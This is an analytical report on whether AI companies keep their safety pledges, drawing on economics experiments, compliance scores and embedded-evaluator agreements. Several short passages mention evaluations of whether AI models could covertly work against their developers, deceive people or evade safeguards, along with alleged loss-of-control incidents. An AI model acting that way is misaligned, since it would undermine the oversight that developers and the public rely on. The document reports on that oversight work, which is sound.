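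Gino and colleagues found more misreporting when monitoring was voluntary than when there was none, even though a significant share of participants chose to be monitored. The amount would have been the same if people who wanted to cheat had simply declined monitoring and honest people had reported truthfully with or without it. The researchers suggest that openly declining to be checked gave people a kind of licence to cheat. Participants who were likely to do badly at the task also tended to decline, so refusing was partly a sign of low skill.

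In *License to Cheat*, more participants accepted monitoring and fewer cheated when they could see one another's choices. This supports asking companies to say publicly whether they admit outside evaluators. It also suggests that companies that refuse evaluators deserve closer attention, although a company might refuse because its safeguards are poor, or to protect its trade secrets, without planning to deceive anyone. Harvard University later found that Gino, who co-wrote the paper, had committed research misconduct in other papers, a finding she disputes. *License to Cheat* was not one of those papers, but it would be sensible to wait for an independent replication before relying on it.

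### Larger stakes, longer games and organisations

Most of these participants could gain only a few dollars by breaking their word. When Woike and Kanngiesser raised the sums tenfold, so that keeping a promise cost $1 instead of 10 cents, the share of workers who kept it fell from 98 to 89 per cent. Repayment without a promise also fell, from 24 to 11 per cent, so promising made about as much difference as before. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sums were still tiny compared with the billions a company may lose by holding back a flagship model.

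Most of the games also end after one decision, and Bhattacharya, Nielsen and Sengupta note that research on promises has concentrated on such static choices. Vanberg's students played eight rounds, each with a new partner, and became about two percentage points less likely to roll with each round. AI developers face the same observers repeatedly, so they have a reputation to protect. But reputation may change how people deceive as well as how often. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2019) studies repeated announcements to investors, who can detect some lies afterwards but not others. A sender who cares about reputation has much less reason to avoid deniable lies than detectable ones.

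These findings are hardest to extend from individuals to organisations. In the promise experiments, the person who made the promise also decided whether to keep it, and keeping it cost them money. In a company, a chief executive may sign a pledge that engineers have to carry out and shareholders pay for. Gino and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people behaved less ethically when a hierarchy spread responsibility among them.

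The people in charge may also change before the promise falls due. Students in Vanberg's experiment treated partners who had received a promise from someone else no better than partners who had received none. A new chief executive's position is somewhat different, because the job comes with the company's obligations and with colleagues who remember them. But if the new executive feels no more bound than those students did, whether the company keeps its pledge will depend on its contracts, its procedures and the people who would object to breaking it.

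## Why firms pledge, and how their motives differ from donors'

The donation experiments help predict what an AI developer will do only to the extent that developers and donors have similar reasons for pledging and for following through. Some reasons overlap, since executives, like donors, want to look generous. But a company may also pledge to avoid regulation, and its executives fulfill the pledge mostly with other people's money.

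### Why people give

The simplest reason people donate is that they care about the cause. This doesn't fully explain giving, because someone who only wanted poor families to have more money would be just as happy if another donor paid. In 1989 and 1990, Andreoni added a second motive, which economists call *warm glow*, the satisfaction people get from their own gift regardless of what others give.

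People also give for the sake of their image. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia recount that Harbaugh modelled donations as a source of prestige, and that Andreoni and Petrie found giving rose strongly when they published donors' photographs with the amounts. Donors also give partly to keep a good opinion of their own character, a motive that the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole were among the first to model, in 2006. And some people give even though they would rather have avoided the fundraiser. In one study, shoppers went out of their way to avoid one standing in a supermarket doorway.

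### Why companies pledge

A company's leaders may believe in what they promise. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that its founders see philanthropy as part of how the company should run. They set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit. But outsiders can't check whether executives are sincere, and those who aren't have good reason to claim the same beliefs.

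Companies also pledge to please the people they depend on. Malhotra (2019), of Stanford's business school, gives the common explanation that a good image helps a company sell its products and hire staff. He adds that some evidence is against this, because customers care about price and not much about corporate virtue. Hiring probably matters more to AI developers than to most companies, since they compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. One of them, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic warning that superintelligence could escape human control, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026).

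Investors mostly want to know what a promise will cost them. Before its stock-market debut in November 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund for public benefit. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings, as saying that announcing such a plan early helps investors "know what they're buying".

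Rivals have a reason to pledge together, because a safeguard they all adopt puts none of them at a disadvantage. A company that has already adopted the safeguard may go further and ask for a law requiring it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) describes a model by Lyon and Salant in which activists force one firm to cut its emissions, and the firm then supports regulation so that its competitors have to do the same.

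Finally, a company may adopt modest limits to avoid stricter government rules, which economists call *regulatory pre-emption*. Malhotra's examples include JUUL, a maker of nicotine vaporisers, which restricted shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours. He thinks it hoped to prevent a ban on all flavoured products or on all shop sales.

### How pre-emption works

Egorov and Harstad model a firm and a regulator that watch each other over time. At any moment the firm can adopt safeguards, or the regulator can impose them. Safeguards cost the firm *c* a year if it adopts them voluntarily and *c* + *k* if the regulator imposes them, where *k* is the added cost of inspections and paperwork. The regulator values the safeguards at *s* a year but spends *q* of that on administration if it imposes them. Both therefore prefer voluntary adoption to regulation. The firm would most like to have no safeguards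 at all, which is the regulator's least preferred outcome.

Neither the firm nor the regulator can settle on a predictable plan. If the regulator expected the firm to act soon, it would wait, and the firm, seeing no threat, would do nothing. If the firm expected the regulator to act soon, it would act first, and the regulator would have done better to wait. In equilibrium, each side acts at an unpredictable time, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

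Let *r* be the rate at which both sides discount the future, and γ the yearly rate at which the regulator steps in. A firm that adopts safeguards pays *c* a year. A firm that waits pays nothing until the regulator acts and *c* + *k* afterwards, which works out at an average of γ(*c* + *k*)/(γ + *r*) a year. The two are equal when

γ = *rc*/*k*

The same reasoning for the regulator gives the yearly rate φ at which the firm adopts safeguards:

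φ = *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q*

Suppose the discount rate is 5 per cent. Safeguards cost the firm $10 million a year, plus $5 million if the regulator imposes them. The regulator values the safeguards at $20 million and would spend $5 million on administration. The first row of the table shows the outcome with these figures, and each of the other rows changes one cost.

| | Firm's yearly rate of acting | Regulator's yearly rate of acting | Average wait for safeguards | Chance that the regulator acts first |
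|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15% | 10% | 4 years | 40% |
| Regulator's administration costs $10 million | 5% | 10% | 6.7 years | 67% |
| Firm's extra cost under regulation is $10 million | 15% | 5% | 5 years | 25% |

The second row shows what Egorov and Harstad call a perverse result. When regulating becomes more expensive, the regulator does it more often. The expense makes the regulator more willing to wait, and the firm takes advantage by delaying its own safeguards, which makes it more likely that the regulator will eventually have to act.

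The firm gains from this arrangement. In the starting case, its costs have a present value of $200 million, compared with $300 million if it had been unable to regulate itself and the regulator had acted on the first day. The regulator gains nothing, because the losses from delay cancel out the administrative savings it hoped for. The people whom the safeguards protect get only five-sixths of the benefit that immediate regulation would have given them.

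All of this assumes that the firm can never drop its safeguards once it has adopted them. If it couldn't credibly commit to keeping them, the regulator would act at once. AI developers' pledges don't meet that condition, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its promise to pause. The model therefore implies that a government able to regulate should hold off only if a company adopts safeguards that would be hard to reverse.

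Many governments cannot act at will, however. Egorov and Harstad summarise a model by David Baron in which a firm concedes just enough that any government attempt to require more would end in gridlock. Congress was at an impasse in September 2026, so American developers faced little immediate threat of federal regulation. Six executives still signed the Joint Commitment that month, although in Egorov and Harstad's model a firm that faces neither a regulator nor a boycott does nothing.

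One explanation is that signing was cheap. If a promise costs a company $100,000 a year and regulation would cost it $5 million a year more, then by the formula for γ the promise is worth making once the yearly chance of regulation reaches one in a thousand. Pre-emption can therefore explain why a company signs even when hardly anybody expects a law, but it less easily explains why a company would give up a flagship release.

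### When customers supply the pressure

Egorov and Harstad also add activists who can start a boycott. Without a regulator, a boycott makes the firm more likely to give in. With an active regulator, a boycott makes public regulation more likely, but the firm adopts safeguards at the same rate as before. That last result depends on assuming that the regulator is indifferent to the boycott itself. A regulator who disliked boycotts would be more tempted to end them, and the firm would have to act sooner to prevent regulation.

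Competition among firms can affect whether a boycott works. LSE USAPP blog's *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries* (2018), a summary of the research, contrasts Shell with Nestlé. When Greenpeace campaigned in 1995 against Shell's plan to sink an old oil-storage platform, drivers could easily fill up elsewhere. Sales at Shell's German stations fell by as much as 40 per cent, and the company gave in. Nestlé dominated its market and held out for more than a decade against boycotts over infant formula, until regulators in many countries stepped in.

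Chatbots look more like petrol than infant formula in this respect, because users can switch in minutes. But drivers knew what Shell planned to do with its platform. Few chatbot users know whether a developer finished its tests before a release, so they can hardly boycott it for failing to. Switching is also harder for businesses that have built software around one company's models.

Egorov and Harstad (2017) note in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* that self-regulation and activism are more common in the United States, and public regulation in Europe. The published version of the model fits this pattern, but this is only modest support because many other differences between the two could produce the same pattern.

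### Whose values, and whose money

In a 2010 article on individual and corporate responsibility, Bénabou and Tirole distinguish three meanings of "corporate responsibility": taking a longer view of profit, doing good on behalf of stakeholders, and philanthropy that a company's insiders initiate.

Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on safety testing. If the tests prevent accidents that would have cost it $60 million, it is taking a longer view of profit. If customers pay $50 million more for a tested product, or staff accept lower wages to work somewhere careful, the company is giving on their behalf, with money they knowingly gave up for that purpose. If neither is true, the managers are spending $50 million of the shareholders' money because they think testing is right.

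An observer who could tell which of these motives lay behind a firm's testing would know what to watch. Testing that pays for itself will stop when it no longer does, for instance because a new law shields developers from lawsuits. Testing on behalf of customers and staff lasts as long as they care about it and can see that it is happening. Testing that depends on the managers' own values can survive some fall in profit, but a new chief executive or a shareholder revolt could end it.

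Anthropic's fund looks partly like insiders' philanthropy, because the company's managers proposed it. But they made it subject to shareholders' approval, and anyone who bought shares in the public offering could read about it first. Investors who approve a gift, or buy shares knowing about it, have to some extent delegated their giving to the company.

### Donors and developers compared

| | Donor | AI developer |
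|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The person who pledged | Mainly shareholders |
| Who might feel guilty about a breach | The person who pledged | Executives and staff, if anyone |
| Who is in charge when the pledge falls due | The person who pledged | Whoever runs the company by then |
| What competition does to the price | Nothing | Raises it when rivals are close |
| Who can see a breach | The charity | Often only the company's own staff |
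| What can make the pledge binding | An irrevocable gift | Its charter, voting rights, contracts or an outside board |

Competition is probably the largest difference. A $5 pledge still costs $5 a week later, but a developer that promises to hold back any dangerous model can't know when it signs how much that will cost. If no rival has a comparable model, a three-month delay costs the developer little more than three months of sales, and some of those customers will buy later. If a rival releases an equally good model in that time, the developer could lose customers for years. Keeping the promise is therefore most expensive when rivals are close, which is also when developers are most tempted to skimp on safety.

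Some companies are more like donors than others. If an executive founded the company, signed the pledge, owns a large share and still makes the decisions, they will bear part of the cost and may well feel guilty if the company breaks the pledge.

A person can put money out of reach, but a company can more easily hand a future decision to someone less tempted, by giving a committee with no stake in its profits the power to veto a release. Whether this works depends on who holds the power and what they stand to gain. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, for example, also holds 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the restructuring in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. If the foundation wants to spend more on good works, it has its own reason to welcome a profitable release.

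The legal form of a promise also affects what outsiders can see. American law requires a nonprofit foundation to spend at least a set fraction of its assets every year, and anyone can read its tax filings. Anthropic instead put its fund in a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University points out that this leaves the decisions with Anthropic and makes transparency voluntary. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities, but that promise is also unenforced.

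### Which donation findings carry over

In San Diego, letting students pledge more than doubled the number who said yes but hardly changed how many paid. AI developers should show a similar gap between pledging and acting, and theirs may well be wider. Pledging spared a student a moment of embarrassment, but it may win a company a White House ceremony and a friendlier hearing from legislators. Larger immediate rewards make a signature weaker evidence of what the signer will do later.

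Students who pledged when they could have paid immediately broke their pledges more often than students who had no such choice, though the samples were small. The same reasoning applies to things a developer could do today. If a company already has its test results but promises to publish them next year, an observer should wonder why it doesn't publish them now. The reasoning doesn't apply to if-then commitments, such as a promise to pause a model if it proves dangerous. A company can't pause a model that doesn't exist yet, so even a sincere company can only promise to do so.

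Thank-you notes seemed to make students more likely to pay what they had pledged, apparently by making them feel worse about backing out. A company has no feelings, and its executives may see public thanks as the reward they pledged for. Thanks might still somewhat influence an executive who signed personally and remains in charge. A public reminder that states the promised action and the date would probably have more effect, because staff and journalists can use it later.

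Danish donors kept more of their promises when they had written down an amount, and Chinese students kept more when they had sworn. Precision should help companies keep promises too, but through their employees, who can point to a precise promise in a meeting. It would be too harsh to judge a developer that won't name a threshold in the same way as the Danish donors who declined to name an amount aloud and later paid very little. Those donors knew what 50 kroner was worth to them, while a developer may not know which threshold makes sense.

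The same caution applies to exit clauses. Most students who said yes and later backed out had chosen odds that left them a way out. Companies that reserve the right to rewrite their frameworks have a better excuse than the students did, because methods of testing models change. That excuse is much weaker for promises that new knowledge hardly affects, such as a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings.

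Nearly all the Danes who paid by phone did so on the day of the collection. Paying took under a minute, so any delay suggested that they weren't going to. Secure data centres take years to build, so a developer that hasn't finished after six months may still be working hard. A better sign that it will keep its promise is that it has started, by hiring staff, signing contracts and setting a budget. Outsiders can sometimes check this long before the promise falls due.

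Users of a social-media application seldom broadcast their donation pledges to friends, but they often fulfilled the ones they did broadcast. Of the findings about donors, this one applies least to AI developers. Developers make nearly all their pledges in public, so a pattern of few but sincere public pledges can't arise from a choice between pledging publicly and privately. Users' friends could also see whether they donated, while the public usually can't see what a developer does internally.

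### Founders who have promised to give their wealth away

At least three of the six executives who signed the Joint Commitment have also promised to give away large parts of their fortunes. Musk and Zuckerberg joined the Giving Pledge, whose members promise to donate at least half their wealth. It has nearly 260 members and cannot force any of them to pay. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites an Institute for Policy Studies report that found the combined wealth of the original American members had grown by 283 per cent in 15 years. Many had gained wealth faster than they gave it away. None of this proves a breach, because members have their whole lives to pay and so can hardly break the pledge before they die.

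Amodei has made two giving pledges. As a student in 2010, he became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their earnings for life. His co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark also joined, and Takvim counts at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees who have made the pledge. The second came in January 2026, when he wrote in an essay that all seven of Anthropic's founders had promised to give away "80% of our wealth", as quoted in NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. He presented this as an obligation on people AI makes rich. In the same essay, according to Fortune (2026), he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

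The terms became clearer in October, when Anthropic published the documents for its public offering. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, citing Fortune, reports that the documents describe the pledge as voluntary and revocable, with no fixed dates or recipients. They also refer to 80 per cent of the founders' personal shares in Anthropic, whereas Amodei had written of wealth. The difference is small for anyone whose fortune is almost entirely in those shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the promised gift at $112 billion at the offering price.

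An observer can reasonably conclude that people who intend to give away $112 billion aren't very greedy, provided they follow through, but not that they will put safety ahead of profit. Suppose that holding back a model would cut the value of a founder's shares by $1 billion. A founder who plans to keep everything would lose the full $1 billion. If the founder plans to give away 80 per cent, the founder would lose $200 million and the charities would lose $800 million. The total loss is the same, and a founder who cares deeply about those charities may find their loss harder to accept than a personal one.

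Some members of Giving What We Can sought high incomes so they could donate more, an approach known as earning to give. Its best-known advocate was Sam Bankman-Fried, a member who went to prison after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. His case is extreme and isn't a fair basis for judging other donors, but it shows that a promise to give money away doesn't limit how a person makes it.

The 2010 pledge is better evidence of character than the 2026 one. Amodei had no company to promote then and little to gain from joining a group with a few dozen members. He also gave up little, since a tenth of a student's income is a small sum and he had no fortune yet. The 2026 pledge involves far more money, but it brought favourable publicity to a company about to sell shares, and the founders can still withdraw it.

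Anthropic's founders are also an exception to the worry that someone else will be in charge when a corporate promise falls due. World Journal reports that a special share gives them 50.1 per cent of shareholder votes. A founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes while holding as little as 2 per cent of the ordinary shares he or she owned at the offering, so the founders could give away nearly all their shares and still control the company. This protects their safety promises from investors who would like to drop them, but it also means that other shareholders can't outvote the founders if the founders drop the promises themselves.

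Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause about a month after Amodei announced the giving pledge, with the same people in charge. When a rival makes progress, a company has more to lose by pausing, but a founder can give shares to charity as easily as before. Someone could therefore make both promises sincerely and keep only the giving pledge.

The giving pledge will also be easier to check. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, but KSL reports that at least one founder planned to give some away within weeks of the offering. Founders can't take back shares they have transferred to a charity or a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did, though he thinks few technology executives have "actually managed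 to empty the safe".

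## What firms did after they pledged

AI developers have been making safety promises since 2023, so before trusting a new one, an observer can ask what share of the earlier ones they kept. This share, the base rate, is hard to calculate because outsiders see little of what happens inside a company and companies sometimes rewrite a promise before it falls due.

### Thirty questions about sixteen companies

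In the most detailed assessment, Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no questions, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.

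The average hides large differences between one promise and another:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for every risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
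| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Reporting what a model can do also advertises it. All sixteen companies qualified for the second row because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. On watermarking they averaged 92 per cent, but many got full marks because they made no images or sound to watermark. The eight that did make images or sound averaged 84 per cent. Without the watermarking questions, the overall average falls to a little under half.

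On protecting model weights, companies scored 17 per cent on average, and eleven scored zero. A zero only means that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient public evidence, so these scores don't establish that companies widely neglected the promise. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences, and they never promised to. If only half of the companies with such defences published anything about them, about ten would have some protection, twice the five that scored above zero, and six would have none.

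A zero is more damaging under the sixth commitment, because companies promised to publish the information. A company that hasn't publicly reported its model's limitations hasn't done what it promised, whatever it knows internally. OpenAI, the top scorer, got zeros for reporting limitations and for reporting appropriate uses. Unless the search missed something, those two zeros are closer to breaches than the eleven zeros for security.

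The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that undermined it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The two people who first scored each company also disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, partly because the commitments are vague.

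The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business practices were already closer to the commitments. Their automated search covered anything the companies had done since the beginning of 2023, so some of the credited steps may have come before the companies signed. Estimating the effect of pledging would require scores for the same companies before they signed, or for similar companies that never did.

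### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, which is easy to check. Four more companies joined the original sixteen after the summit, and by METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a framework.

The firms' safety frameworks were mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review by Stelling and colleagues, graded them against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries and gave scores from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or specified the level of capability at which it would stop development. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, which grades safety practices more generally, gave no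 company a grade above C+.

Each company chooses its own thresholds under the Seoul text, so it can get a low grade without breaking a promise. A company that publishes a vague framework and follows it can still score 10 per cent. These grades mostly measure how much the companies promised, while the White House scores measure how much they did, so averaging the two would not give a meaningful base rate.

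In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. None of the four had yet promised outsiders employee-like access, so at least some developers did more than they had publicly committed to.

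### Late reports

A company can breach a promise, openly revise it, or quietly let it lapse by ceasing to act on it without withdrawing it. Disputes over individual AI companies are often about which of these happened.

xAI provides one of the few clear breaches, because it set itself a date. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May, and TechCrunch reported that xAI's official channels didn't acknowledge it. The company published the framework in August. The harm from a three-month delay may have been small, but nobody needs to interpret anything to see that the company was late.

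It is less clear whether Google kept its commitments. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It said the release was experimental and a report would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short report in April. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The White House text required reports on "significant" public releases, and a model that paying customers could already use seems to qualify. If a company can postpone its report by calling a release experimental, the promise doesn't protect the model's first users.

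OpenAI gave a different explanation when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That was a fair description in 2025, when OpenAI had stronger models. But the commitments OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful overall than the frontier of that time, which included GPT-4, so a literal reading would probably include GPT-4.1. OpenAI could argue that "frontier" was always meant to move, and the text is vague enough to make that defensible.

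### Computing power for alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised to dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised share.

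OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI didn't withdraw the promise or publish an account of the computing power it had provided, so this is a quiet lapse, at least so far. The four years don't end until July 2027, though, and the promise didn't specify how much the team would get in any one year.

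The promise also became easier to keep over time. Suppose a developer had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and promised 20 of them to alignment research. If its total tripled every year, it would have 8,100 units four years later, and 20 units would be about 0.25 per cent of that. At that rate, OpenAI could claim to have met the promise in 2027 by giving up computing power it would hardly miss. The researchers apparently didn't get the computing power in the first year, when providing it would have been a real sacrifice.

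### Anthropic's rewritten policy

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, the company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It said that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone.

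This reason is coherent, and in a prisoner's dilemma it is correct. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and already had competitors. By 2026, the prospect of federal rules that would bind everyone had faded, and the safeguards had turned out to be harder than the company had hoped. A May 2024 study by the research organisation RAND examined what it would take to protect model weights from thieves, and the highest levels of security looked out of reach for a company acting alone. That supports Anthropic's claim that it couldn't have met its own standard. It also means the company had good reason to doubt the promise for well over a year before changing it, while outsiders could still cite the pledge as a reason to trust Anthropic.

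Anthropic replaced the pledge with other commitments, including regular reports on the risks of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first report about models automating AI research, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Anthropic published a second report in August. Observers can learn more from documents like these than from a pledge the company had never had to act on. But the reports don't replace the old policy's public statement of what Anthropic would do if its safeguards failed.

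These cases are a poor guide to how often companies keep their commitments, because journalists and campaigners look for broken promises and rarely cover a safety report that came out on time. Judging only by the disputes in this section, companies would seem to keep almost none of their commitments, but Wang and colleagues found public evidence for about half of what they checked.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

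By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both acted on their September promises to give outside evaluators employee-like access, though to different extents.

Anthropic took its first step within a week. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each side expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. The question of who pays matters here because Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and an evaluator with a large commercial interest in the industry may hesitate to publish a damaging finding.

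Negotiations with METR, an outside evaluator, were difficult because both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The companies were worried about trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access.

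Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. This arrangement is close to what Amodei promised. Not seeing the model architecture is a real limit, although METR can probably do most of its work without it.

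Other evaluators of Anthropic have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. So an observer who reads that an organisation is "evaluating" Anthropic needs to know which tier it is in.

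### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI began by publishing its own view of how such assessments should work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company had named four areas and seven principles, one of which would give it time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

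The agreements differ a good deal. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

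The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI are the easiest to compare:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged legal information, model architecture | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
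| Control over publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential information, whose effect Apollo can explain |

The two sets of publication rights are fairly similar. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The larger difference is in what the assessors can see and whom they can ask. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

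These rules would make it much harder to find out whether managers ignore their safety staff. An employee who wants to report that a manager overruled a failed test may not be on the approved list, and a rule that involves the company would discourage most people from trying. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

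Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessment teams. The company also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is worth bearing in mind, but the footnote is OpenAI's own.)

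The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that people should be glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but should also say clearly that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its White House commitments and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He seems right that the programme falls short, since employees don't normally need permission to speak to each colleague. OpenAI has so far kept part of Altman's promise and could still keep the rest, because it calls this a pilot and a first phase, and Altman gave no date.

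OpenAI may not have signed its 2026 agreements with outside assessors entirely by choice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company at about the same time, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its systems. A company facing that lawsuit would have wanted outside assessors even if Altman had never promised them. Some of the assessors also already knew its models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR and Apollo among the outside groups that had tested o3 before release. The 2026 agreements go further than those tests, but observers shouldn't attribute the whole relationship to the pledge.

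### The Joint Commitment after two months

The Joint Commitment, which the companies also call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, sets no deadline for appointing the external auditor or the board committee.

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the most visible steps on auditors, and both have linked their evaluators to the agreement. But the agreement calls for an outsider to judge whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An organisation that studies one training run, or one chapter of a risk report, does only part of that. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer because it also covers the company's practices. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method, so each can decide for itself how much examination is enough.

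By early December, there was much less public evidence that Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had appointed an auditor under the agreement. As with the zeros for weight security, this doesn't prove that they had done nothing. Google and Meta had already worked with METR in the spring, and two months is a short time to negotiate access to a company's most valuable secrets. If they still haven't named an auditor after a year, that will be much stronger evidence of inaction.

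OpenAI could meet the agreement's provision on board committees without doing anything new, because it had set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024 and later put it under an independent chair. Outsiders can usually find out whether a committee exists and who sits on it, but it is much harder to learn whether it ever makes the company fix a problem, unless the committee or one of the auditors publishes what it found.

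### Chemical plants, banks and climate targets

The record of AI safety pledges is only three years old, but other industries have longer ones. In 1989 the American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. The association didn't require outside inspection in the early years and didn't punish members that fell short.

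King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government. They found that heavier polluters were more likely to join, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), using different methods, estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

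One explanation is that membership gave dirty companies some protection from criticism and regulation, which made cleaning up less urgent. This is a worrying precedent for AI because it suggests that a pledge can be worse than no pledge. The comparison is inexact, since Responsible Care attracted the worst performers, whereas the government invited the leading AI developers to sign first, and the early signatories scored higher than the later ones. The law also required plants to report their emissions, which gave King and Lenox the data they needed. Nobody has comparable figures for the safety of AI developers, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for years.

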